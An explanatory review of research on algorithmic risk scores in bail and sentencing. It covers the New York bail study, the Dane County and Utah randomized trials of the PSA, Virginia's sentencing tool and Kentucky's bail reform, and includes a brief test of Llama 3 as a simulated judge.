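In a vignette experiment, judges read descriptions of cases and say what they would decide. Only some of the judges see a risk score. Researchers can give the same case to a hundred judges, change one detail at a time, and finish in an afternoon. They can also ask for a prediction and a decision separately, which helps with omitted payoffs. If a score changes a judge's risk estimate but not the sentence, the judge was probably giving weight to something else.

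A vignette experiment on pretrial release can show that advice changed decisions but not that it improved them, because an invented defendant never attends or misses court. Researchers could use real files with known outcomes, but they would have to choose defendants whom a judge had released, and who are therefore likely to be safer than average. Judges may also decide differently when nobody's freedom depends on the answer. Vignettes are more useful for legal questions with a clear answer, because researchers can check the judge's answer without waiting for an outcome.

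### When advice in one case affects the next

All randomized trials of this kind assume that cases are independent. Raji and Liu object that the same judge decides many cases and forms habits. A judge who sees a score in only half of all cases might ignore it to treat everyone consistently. Or the judge might learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply this in cases without a score, so that the tool also influences the decisions meant to be unaided.

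Their three models concentrate on how past cases change the follow rate. In the simplest version of each, *b* is the judge's starting follow rate and *a* measures how strongly experience changes it:

- **Exposure:** follow rate = *b* + *a* × the share of past cases in which the judge saw advice.
- **Limited capacity:** follow rate = *b* − *a* × the share of past cases in which the judge saw a high-risk prediction.
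- **Low trust:** follow rate = *b* − *a* × the share of past cases in which the judge saw a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

In each model, a judge's decision in the current case depends on whether the judge had advice in earlier cases. A trial that shows advice in half of all cases may therefore poorly predict what will happen when a court shows it in all of them.

Suppose a tool would lead to 20 more cash bail orders per 100 cases if the judge always followed it. Under the exposure model, let *b* be 10% and *a* be 40%. In a trial with advice in half the cases, the follow rate settles at 30%, and advice adds 6 cash bail orders per 100 cases. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, the follow rate rises to 50% and advice adds 10, so the trial underestimated the effect of full adoption.

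Limited capacity instead makes the trial overestimate the effect. Let *b* be 50% and *a* 40%, and suppose that the tool rates half of all defendants as high risk. The follow rate is 40% in the trial but only 30% after full adoption, so the effect falls from 8 extra orders to 6. Low trust also leads to an overestimate. However, as Raji and Liu acknowledge, the low-trust model doesn't really fit bail, because a judge who orders cash bail never sees how the person would have behaved on release.

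An earlier analysis of the Dane County data tested whether cases affected one another and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected the habits they describe. It checked whether the order of cases with and without the PSA mattered, but the judge saw the PSA in about half of all cases regardless of the order. A habit that depends on that share would have looked the same under any order.

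To see how large the problem could be, researchers took the Dane County cases, which one judge had decided, and divided them among two or three simulated judges who behaved according to the models. The estimated effect of the PSA on decisions was largest when one simulated judge saw it in every case and the other in none. Changing how often each judge saw the advice changed the estimate by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but made little difference for white men. The estimated effect was smaller when the advice rated more people as high risk or was less accurate.

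These results show what would happen if the models were right, but they don't show that the real judge behaved this way. The simulation also treated the judge's recorded decisions as unaided, although the judge had seen the PSA in about half of those cases.

The proposed remedy is to randomize across judges as well as cases. With 30 judges, for example, a court could give ten of them advice in every case, ten in half of their cases and ten in none. If the judges who always get advice follow it more often than those who get it half the time, the difference gives the court a rough estimate of how much habit affects their decisions.

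Randomizing across judges takes many more judges than most bail courts have. With only two, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the advice or from one judge being stricter. An experiment as large as the JudgeGPT one in Pakistan would not have this problem. A smaller court could randomize across cases first, then check whether judges follow the advice more or less often once they see the tool every day.

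## Do models predict better than judges?

Courts usually adopt a predictive tool because they believe it predicts better than judges do. In New York City, a well-built model probably predicted missed court dates better than many judges did. The evidence is weaker for the simpler tools that most courts use.

### How well the tools predict

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments. They found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 and described the instruments' predictive validity as typically good to excellent. Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in 16 independent studies of sentencing tools, each with more than 500 people, and described performance as poor to moderate. The pretrial range lies entirely inside the sentencing range, so the reviews differ mainly in how they describe the AUCs.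 Researchers have no agreed scale for labeling an AUC as poor, moderate, good or excellent.

An invented example shows what a fairly typical AUC means in practice. Suppose that a court releases 1,000 people, of whom 200 miss court, and that a tool sorts them into three groups:

| Risk group | People | Missed court | Came to court | Share who missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 440 | 40 | 400 | 9% |
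| Medium | 350 | 70 | 280 | 20% |
| High | 210 | 90 | 120 | 43% |

The AUC here is 0.70, and a high-risk person is almost five times as likely to miss court as a low-risk one. But most of the high-risk people came to court. A judge who jailed all of them would prevent 90 of the 200 missed court dates, but would also jail 120 people who would have turned up. The other 110 missed dates would still happen.

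Violence is harder to predict because it is rare. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that typically fewer than 1% to 3% of people on pretrial release are rearrested for a violent crime. If the average is 2% and a violence flag triples a person's risk, 94 of 100 flagged people will still not be rearrested for violence.

The published AUCs may also be somewhat too high. Fazel and colleagues found higher values in small studies and in studies that a tool's developers helped to write. They rated 14 of the 16 larger studies at high risk of bias. In many American studies, for example, researchers had records from only one state, so they counted people who moved to another state and committed a crime there as not having reoffended. Of the two studies that checked calibration, one found that a tool for sexual offences predicted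 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing wrong. If two people sell the same drugs but only one lives on a heavily policed street, that person is more likely to be rearrested. A tool that gives this person a higher score may predict rearrest correctly but be a poor guide to which of the two commits more crime.

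*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* counts convictions instead, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. But convictions miss even more of the crimes people commit. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin recommend checking tools against several measures, including filed charges and self-reports. Missed court dates are easier to measure because the court knows who turned up. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies that use this measure.

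None of this shows whether a tool predicts better than a judge. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that tools should be compared with unaided judgment, not perfection, and that decades of research in many fields favour statistical prediction. To check this for bail, researchers need a way to assess judges' predictions, but judges record only their decisions.

### The New York bail study

The best-known attempt is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), which used records of arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) later reanalysed the data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and counted about 758,000 cases that required a decision on pretrial release.

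Kleinberg and colleagues trained gradient boosted trees, a machine learning model made of a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, which the study often calls "crime".

To deal with selective labels, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants, as Angelova and colleagues did later. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 15 of them miss court. The researchers can use the model to choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. If six of those ten missed court, the remaining 80 include 12 who did, three fewer than under the strict judge. The records show how all 90 behaved, so this comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would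 have behaved if released.

This works only for making a lenient judge stricter. A rule that replaced judges would release some people whom every judge would have jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under several assumptions about these people, including some in which judges had seen worrying signs missing from the data.

In one simulation, the model's rule reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. A court could also choose a smaller amount of each gain. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the rule could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These results partly address the concern that judges predicted missed court dates less accurately because they were also trying to prevent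 violence or treat racial groups more equally.

### What the judges got wrong

The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in their account of the study. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient judges did, but they drew the extra people from all levels of risk instead of starting with the riskiest.

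Many of the judges' errors involved the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Someone who has repeatedly missed court dates might therefore go free after a misdemeanor arrest, while someone with a clean record stays in jail on a serious charge. The charge is probably what stands out most in the file, but it is not always the best predictor of whether the person will return to court.

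The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. This model did better than the judges. It had learned how judges usually react to a given kind of file, including their usual mistakes, but it did not capture what made them depart from that pattern in a particular case. If those departures had mostly reflected useful information, such as a good explanation from a defence lawyer, the model should have done worse than they did. Its success suggests that the departures were often noise.

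*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists consistency as one of the main advantages of formulas. A formula gives identical cases identical scores, whereas two judges may treat them differently, and so may the same judge on different days. But a formula can be consistently wrong, so consistency helps only if the formula is good.

### Could the judges have had good reasons?

Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about what judges wanted. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, is more cautious and counts a judge as making systematic mistakes only if no combination of preferences and private information would make the judge's decisions sensible.

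Roughly, the test compares defendants who are alike in the ways that might affect how much the judge wants to release them, such as race and age. Within this group, a judge who predicts accurately should release people below a certain level of risk and jail those above it. Suppose the judge releases some people whose records put them in the highest tenth for predicted risk, and 45% of them miss court. The judge also jails some people from the lowest tenth, and data from more lenient judges show that at most 30% of them would have missed court. No single limit can justify both choices, because a judge who accepts a 45% risk should also accept a 30% one.

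Private information can't justify the judge's choices here, because the 45% and the 30% describe the people the judge chose to release and to jail after using whatever the judge knew about them.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had decided at least 5,000. They varied which characteristics could affect the judges' preferences:

| What may affect the judge's preferences | Judges who failed the test (of 25) |
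|---|---|
| No characteristics | 6 |
| Race | 6 |
| Race and age | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 |

These counts account for the failures that running many tests will produce by chance. They are minimums, because a judge can make mistakes too small or too scattered for the test to detect. When the researchers counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a bad outcome, at least 64% of the judges failed the test.

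The judges who failed the test reacted too little to differences in risk, as Kleinberg and colleagues had also found. These judges' clearest mistakes all involved people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. When the researchers tested only decisions about people in the middle of the risk range, every judge passed.

The test still assumes that anything outside the chosen characteristics can change the judge's estimate of risk, but not how much the judge wants to avoid jailing the person. The mother who is her young son's only carer breaks this assumption, because her situation makes her riskier and also gives the judge a reason to release her. If enough cases were like hers, a judge could fail the test without predicting badly. Such cases seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the data can't rule that out.

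The reanalysis is also less favourable to replacing judges than the headline figures from 2018. Rambachan found that using an algorithm where judges make systematic mistakes is at least as good as leaving those decisions to the judges. Replacing judges in all cases gave mixed results. Even among judges who had failed the test, replacing them fully brought no gain or did worse in the worst case when the researchers gave needless detention a middling weight (0.3 to 0.8 on their scale). So the model's advantage was concentrated among people at the extremes, and a court has less reason to prefer it for the cases in between.

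### Contests in the laboratory

In laboratory studies, researchers don't have to guess what judges wanted, because they can ask people for predictions. Participants read short descriptions of real defendants and earn money for accurate predictions, which the researchers compare with a formula's.

The most famous of these studies, by Dressel and Farid in 2018, compared COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument, with untrained online workers. COMPAS did no better than the workers. Campaigners against risk scores have cited this result widely, and *Psychological AI* repeats it as a reason to doubt complicated proprietary tools.

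However, Dressel and Farid told participants after each prediction whether they had been right. This helps a lot, because someone who starts out expecting nearly everyone to reoffend soon learns how often people actually do and which facts tend to go with reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in a contest that Lin and colleagues (2020) ran without immediate feedback. Judges get little feedback, so their situation is much closer to that contest.

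The tidy descriptions also helped participants, who didn't have to pick the relevant facts out of a messy file and couldn't be distracted by upsetting but uninformative details.

But a tidy summary also takes away the main advantage a judge might have over a formula, which is knowing other facts about the case, such as that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital. The laboratory contests therefore mostly test whether people can combine a few recorded facts as well as a formula can. People usually can't without feedback, though they sometimes can with practice and feedback. Experiments on online workers can't show whether judges gain more from the rest of the file than they lose by being distracted.

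### From better predictions to better advice

The New York results also don't carry over automatically to the tools that courts use. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine learning model, while the PSA adds up points for nine facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one criminal justice agency, Pennsylvania's parole board, that uses advanced machine learning to assess risk. (They also note that machine learning has not consistently beaten older methods at predicting crime, perhaps because a handful of facts about age and record doesn't contain many complicated patterns to find.)

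More recent comparisons with tools in use have had mixed results. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations alone led to more errors than the judge's decisions, but Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in the city they studied did worse than the local algorithm when they overrode it. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so the old results may no longer hold even there.

More importantly, the figures of 24.7% and 41.9% are for a rule that judges always follow. Rambachan and Ludwig call their own version of this a thought exercise, since judges make the final decision in practice. If New York's judges had instead switched to the model's choice in a random fifth of the cases where they disagreed with it, about as often as the Dane County judge switched, the reduction in crime would have been about 5% rather than 24.7%.

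The result could also be better or worse than that. Judges who followed the model mainly for people at very high or very low risk would get more of the benefit from the same number of changed decisions. Judges who knew when to reject its advice could in principle do better than the rule. But judges might accept advice to jail people and reject advice to release them. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin note that many judges are unwilling to release people whatever their score. A court could then jail more people, although the simulation predicted it would jail fewer.

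The comparisons therefore give reason to think that New York's bail decisions could have been much better. They don't measure how much judges would improve with the model's advice, because none of the judges in the simulation saw the model.

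## What did the randomized trial in Dane County find?

In the Dane County, Wisconsin, trial, the judge received the PSA in half of all first hearings. Unlike the New York simulation, the trial could therefore compare real decisions made with and without the PSA. The advice changed some decisions but made no detectable difference to new crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

### How the county ran the trial

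Dane County includes Madison, the state capital, and had about 540,000 residents in 2018. Its criminal justice council began looking into risk assessment instruments partly because of concern about racial disparities, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report. In 2017 the council decided to introduce the PSA and test it at the same time, together with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School.

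The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years. In the half of hearings where the judge received the PSA, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer could see it too, so the trial measured its effect on the whole hearing. For example, a defence lawyer might have used a low score to argue for release, and the judge might have responded more to the argument than to the score itself. A lawyer might also have told a client about the scores, which would weaken the assumption that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

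The trial covered only people who were still in custody. Someone arrested for a misdemeanor could pay a standard amount and leave before any hearing, but anyone facing a felony charge had to see a commissioner (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). The county was making other changes at about this time, such as shortening the wait for a hearing and sending more text reminders of court dates. These changes applied to both groups in the trial, so they don't bias the comparison. But the reminders may have prevented some missed court dates that better bail decisions could otherwise have prevented.

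### How much the advice changed decisions

The most detailed analysis so far uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the trial's cases. The table uses the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published:

| Share of cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
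| **All disagreements** | **30.1%** | **24.5%** |
| All cash bail orders | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation less often when shown it, by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. The judge imposed cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when the PSA recommended against it. These changes nearly cancelled out, so about as many people got cash bail as without the PSA, but they were partly different people.

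In the first year's data, which covered 2,262 arrests, Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied much less when the judge had the printout. A county that wants similar defendants to get similar treatment might count this as a benefit even if crime doesn't fall.

It is less clear whether the new decisions were more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions, whether they judged them by missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime. The results were similar for men and women, and for white and non-white arrestees. They also found no clear sign that the judge had become better at choosing when to override the PSA, either when it recommended cash bail or when it recommended a signature bond.

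This is fairly weak evidence that the advice didn't help. The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the published counts gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points for new crime. The advice changed the judge's choice in only about 5.6% of cases, so even if nearly all of those changes corrected errors, the interim data might not have shown a significant improvement.

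### The PSA without the judge

If the PSA's recommendations had been final, about 36% of arrestees would have received cash bail, compared with 25% under the unaided judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives, but they found no significant difference in false negatives.

The judge's advantage is easiest to see for violent crime. In 195 cases, the unaided judge gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail. Suppose 10% of these people had a new violent arrest, compared with about 5% of all arrestees in the data. Following the PSA would then have meant cash bail for about 20 people who had a new violent arrest and 175 who did not. It would also have meant releasing 89 people to whom the judge gave cash bail. Even if none of those 89 would have had a new violent arrest, the PSA would have made 175 − 20 − 89 =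 66 more errors than the judge.

This counts both kinds of error equally. If a false positive is ℓ times as bad as a false negative, the PSA's extra cost in this example is at least 175ℓ − 20 − 89ℓ, or 86ℓ − 20. The judge therefore does better whenever ℓ is above about 0.23. Using the real outcomes and allowing for chance, the researchers found these thresholds:

| Outcome | The evidence favours the unaided judge if a false positive is at least |
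|---|---|
| New violent crime | 0.35 times as bad as a false negative |
| Missed court date | 1.63 times as bad |
| Any new crime | 1.78 times as bad |

The last figure comes from the version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in September 2025, whose main text covers only new crime. Below each threshold, the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the PSA alone.

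The threshold is lowest for violent crime because violent crime is rare, so nearly all of the PSA's extra cash bail orders would have been unnecessary. But many people would consider a violent crime more than three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail order, and for them even this result is inconclusive. If both errors are equally bad, the evidence favours the judge on violent crime but is inconclusive on missed court dates and new crime overall. The published abstract says replacing the judge with the PSA gives worse results, which is a slightly stronger claim than these thresholds support.

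Some of the PSA's poor performance may be due to the cut-off local officials chose rather than to the scores. If they had reserved cash bail for people with a score of 6, the same scores would have produced fewer false positives.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which the judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to show it only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were both fairly high and the person had a violence flag. Compared with never showing the PSA, this rule would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

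### Why crime and missed court dates did not change

The final results from January 2024 cover the whole trial. The judge's decisions changed noticeably for people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime:

| Decision for people with a new-crime score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

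Across all cases, 28% of people had a new arrest or citation for a crime when the judge had the PSA, compared with 27% when the judge did not. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

This is probably partly because the advice changed too few decisions. In the interim data, it moved a net 3.6% of cases from signature bonds to cash bail and 2.0% the other way. Even if everyone moved to cash bail would otherwise have committed a crime, and cash bail had stopped them all, the rate of new crime would have fallen by only 3.6 percentage points. The realistic effect is much smaller, because most of them would probably not have committed a crime anyway.

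Danser and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Severson and colleagues found a much stronger pattern in New Mexico.

However, the weak pattern may partly reflect the judge's decisions. If the judge released high-scoring people mainly when something else in their files was reassuring, those released would have missed court less often than their scores suggested. Cash bail or supervision might also have kept some of them coming to court. The trial also did not include people with minor charges who paid and left before a hearing, so the participants' risks may have been more alike.

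If poor prediction is the main explanation, standalone accuracy matters a lot. The county could have learned without a trial, by checking the scores against its own records, that they barely separated people who came to court from people who didn't. Good results from other states would not have shown this.

The other explanation is that bail seldom changes what people do. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave after one decision, such as a signature bond, but not after another, such as low cash bail. At a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 people in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 respond to bail, fewer than one person in 100 behaves differently because of the advice.

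A tool could then predict perfectly and still be of little use. If 270 of 1,000 arrestees would commit a new crime on a signature bond, a perfect tool would identify exactly those 270, for an AUC of 1.0. If the judge orders cash bail for all 270 but this prevents only 50 of them from committing a crime, the judge restricts the other 220 for no benefit. The usual way of counting errors would still score all 1,000 decisions as correct.

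The 5% estimate is also uncertain. It assumes that cash bail never causes anyone to commit a crime, although the same research group's Utah study allows for that possibility. The estimate is also weak evidence about longer detention, which could prevent crime simply by keeping people in jail. The trial barely tested longer detention, because the extra cash bail for people who scored 5 was mostly $500 or less and the PSA did not change the average time in jail.

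Both explanations may be true. Better predictions could help with the first problem, but for the second, a county would need to find something that changes behaviour more than cash bail does, or accept that it could give more people signature bonds without much increase in crime.

A recent child protection trial shows that a risk score can improve outcomes when officials have a useful way to act on it. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomized whether supervisors saw a risk score for each of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, they arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Foster care and family services may do more to prevent maltreatment than cash bail does to prevent crime.

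The Dane County researchers are now working on "triage scores", which would predict what is likely to happen both with and without bail, according to Impact Labs' *Triage Scores*. A judge could then see whether bail is likely to make a difference, as well as whether the person is risky.

### Llama 3 on the same cases

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They told it that it was a judge in Dane County and gave it the facts behind each person's PSA. They instructed it to order cash bail if the risk of missed court dates or new crime was too high, and release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high. The model had to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail, then explain its choice.

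Llama 3 was harsher than the judge and produced substantially more false positives, overall and in every group the researchers checked. Its false negative rate did not differ significantly from the judge's. In the 2024 version of the paper, its decisions were also less accurate overall.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 is far less capable than current models, and the researchers tried only one prompt. The model also had much less information than the judge, who could read the police officer's account and hear from the lawyers. A stronger model given the same few facts would have the same disadvantage.

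The prompt also did not define "too high", so some of the model's false positives may have come from its using a strict cut-off rather than from poor predictions. No judge saw the model's answers or explanations, so the test measured only the model's accuracy on its own.

### Would the results be the same elsewhere?

The trial took place in one county with very few decision-makers, and the interim analysis treats all the decisions as those of a single judge. Another judge might have followed the PSA more often, or known better when to override it. Because the judge saw the PSA in half the cases, habits formed in those cases may have affected the unaided decisions. The PSA is a simple tool, so the results may not apply to one that predicts much better.

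The same lab has worked on trials in other places. A document published by Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa politics site, describes plans for one in Polk and Linn counties, with two years of randomization and two years of follow-up. The Utah trial now has results from 9,855 cases in four counties, and the judges there started from a very different position:

| Share of cases | Utah, without the PSA | Utah, with the PSA |
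|---|---|---|
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended release | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge chose release, PSA recommended otherwise | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All cash bail orders | 81.7% | 76.4% |

When the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher in Dane County and more lenient in Utah, where seeing it led judges to release more people.

The Utah advice probably reduced errors. Applying the method from the Dane County analysis to the counts and rearrest rates that Imai and colleagues published gives about 8 more failed releases and 44 more successful ones per 1,000 cases, or about 36 fewer errors, with a margin of error of about 17. On this measure, the advice helps as long as a false positive is at least about a fifth as bad as a false negative.

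But this doesn't show that judges got better at telling who was risky. About 16% of the extra people they released had a new arrest, compared with 12% of the people released by unaided judges. When judges order cash bail for four people out of five, almost anything that leads them to release more people will remove more false positives than it adds false negatives. Imai and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this: the more heavily they penalized cash bail, the more often they found that judges did better with the PSA.

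The PSA's formula was the same in both states, but the local rules for turning scores into recommendations differed, as did the people arrested, the information at the hearing, and how strict the judges already were. A court that knew only how well the PSA's scores predict could not have told whether the advice would lead its judges to release more people, as in Utah, or about the same number, as in Dane County.

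## What happened when courts adopted risk scores?

Most courts that adopted a risk assessment instrument never ran a trial like the one in Dane County, so researchers have had to estimate the effects from court records. These studies cover more judges and sometimes many years, so they can show whether judges keep using the advice. In the three best-studied places, judges changed their decisions when they began receiving the advice, but the change later shrank.

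| Place | Start | Decision | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | July 2002 | Sentences for drug, theft and fraud felonies | An alternative to jail or prison for people with low scores |
| Kentucky | June 2011 | Bail | Release without money bail for people with low or moderate scores |
| Travis County, Texas | January 2013 | Bail | Release or detention, based partly on a new score |

### Virginia's sentencing tool

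In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a tool to select them. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record, employment and marital status. It predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community.

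The tool covered people with no violent convictions for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If someone scored below the cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment". This usually meant probation, though someone facing prison might get a shorter jail term instead.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges responded to the tool. According to their *Online Appendix* (2023), people just above the cut-off got sentences about 1.75 months longer than people just below it, in a group whose average sentence was about 10.7 months. An earlier version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found a six-percentage-point difference in the chance of incarceration. But judges gave an alternative punishment to only 44% of the people recommended for one, and they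 gave one to 16% of the people who had a score but no recommendation.

The researchers then compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones, before and after courts adopted the tool. Incarceration among eligible defendants did not detectably fall. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have responded to an unticked box as well as a ticked one, although the state had meant the tool only to reduce punishment.

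Reoffending did not detectably fall either, although moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime. The main estimate is a rise of 0.8 percentage points in new felony convictions within three years, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. A fall of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely if the comparison with ineligible defendants is fair. The appendix reports 18 estimates with different samples, time periods and measures of reoffending, and none shows a statistically significant fall.

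### Why reoffending did not fall

One reason is that the tool predicted little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.579 where chance is 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model with more information, and it reached only 0.591. They suspect both figures were low because the defendants were similar, all having committed fairly minor nonviolent offences. Researchers validating Virginia's tool could have correctly concluded that it was about as good as the available records allowed.

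The tool's scores predicted reoffending to some extent. Among those who avoided jail and prison, the tenth with the highest scores reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the tenth with the lowest. If, in every 100 cases, judges used the tool to lock up five people from the highest tenth instead of five from the lowest, about 0.7 fewer people per 100 would reoffend (5 × 14%). Even a fairly large change in who went to prison could therefore have had only a small effect on crime.

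Judges also had reasons unrelated to prediction for rejecting the advice. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more earlier terms in adult jail or prison added nine. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and many of them grow out of crime. Among people with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 got sentences about 24% shorter. Women and unemployed people also got shorter sentences.

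These judges might have had information showing that young defendants were less risky than their scores implied. To check this, the researchers also controlled for the risk predicted by their own model, and the age gap barely changed. The judges could still have had such information, but mercy is a simpler explanation.

Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies, including the New York bail study, may have mistaken this kind of mercy for bad prediction. They are probably right about some decisions, but five of the 25 New York judges failed Rambachan and Ludwig's test even when it allowed for different treatment by race and age. Mercy towards the young therefore can't explain all the apparent mistakes there.

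A third possibility is that prison made high-risk people more likely to commit crimes later, which cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. The researchers found no sign of this near the cut-off. People just above it got harsher sentences and were eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and six points less likely within seven. People with much higher scores may have reacted differently.

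### What if judges had always followed the tool?

The researchers also simulated sentences under strict adherence to the recommendations. The table shows two versions:

| Rule for people below the cut-off | Change in incarceration | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to jail or prison | −19 points | +12 points |
| People facing jail avoid it, and people facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7 points | +8 points |
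| What judges actually did | No detectable change | About +4 points |

Virginia could therefore have reduced incarceration substantially with the same scores if judges had followed them, but the gap between younger and older defendants would have been much larger. The simulation does not show whether crime would have fallen, because it did not predict what people would have done under different sentences.

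In two further versions, everyone above the cut-off got the average sentence for people with the same score and guidelines. Incarceration fell by seven percentage points in one and rose by five in the other. The rise may be an artefact of using averages, because the average sentence is rarely zero even in a group where many people avoid jail.

The effect on racial disparities is less clear. Black defendants got sentences about 15% longer than defendants of other races with the same risk score and recommended sentence, or about 12% longer when the researchers compared decisions by the same judge. But the researchers detected no change in the statewide racial gap after courts adopted the tool, and in the simulations the gap sometimes grew and sometimes shrank.

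Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that racial disparities grew in the courts of judges who responded most to the cut-off. Relative to white defendants, black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about four percentage points and their sentence length by about 17%. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to make exceptions for white defendants with high scores. The researchers call the wider disparity a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because judges who respond strongly to a tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

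### Kentucky's new advice

In Kentucky, researchers can separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. The state has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. By early 2011, its tool gave each defendant up to 24 points and converted the total to a low, moderate or high risk level. Within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge to describe the case and could mention the risk level. The judge set bail in a few minutes.

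In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The formula stayed the same when the law took effect, so the tool's standalone accuracy did too, but judges' decisions changed immediately. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

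The state began recommending lenient bail for defendants who scored below 14. About 90% of all defendants qualified, nearly three times the share whom judges had been releasing without money bail. A cut-off of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

Part of the 15-point rise might still have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright therefore looked at people near the boundary between moderate and high risk:

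1. After the law, people just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than people just above it.
2. Some of this gap came from the different labels, "moderate" and "high", and from a difference in earlier felony convictions. Both differences had existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points.
3. Subtracting one from the other leaves 6.2 points. Only 16% of people with a score of 14 got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.
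4. Judges had probably used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. If the old 6.5-point gap came entirely from the labels, it would have been about 8.1 points with the labels in use every time (6.5 ÷ 0.8). The extra 1.6 points would then be due to the labels, leaving 4.6 for the recommendation, or an increase of just under 30%.

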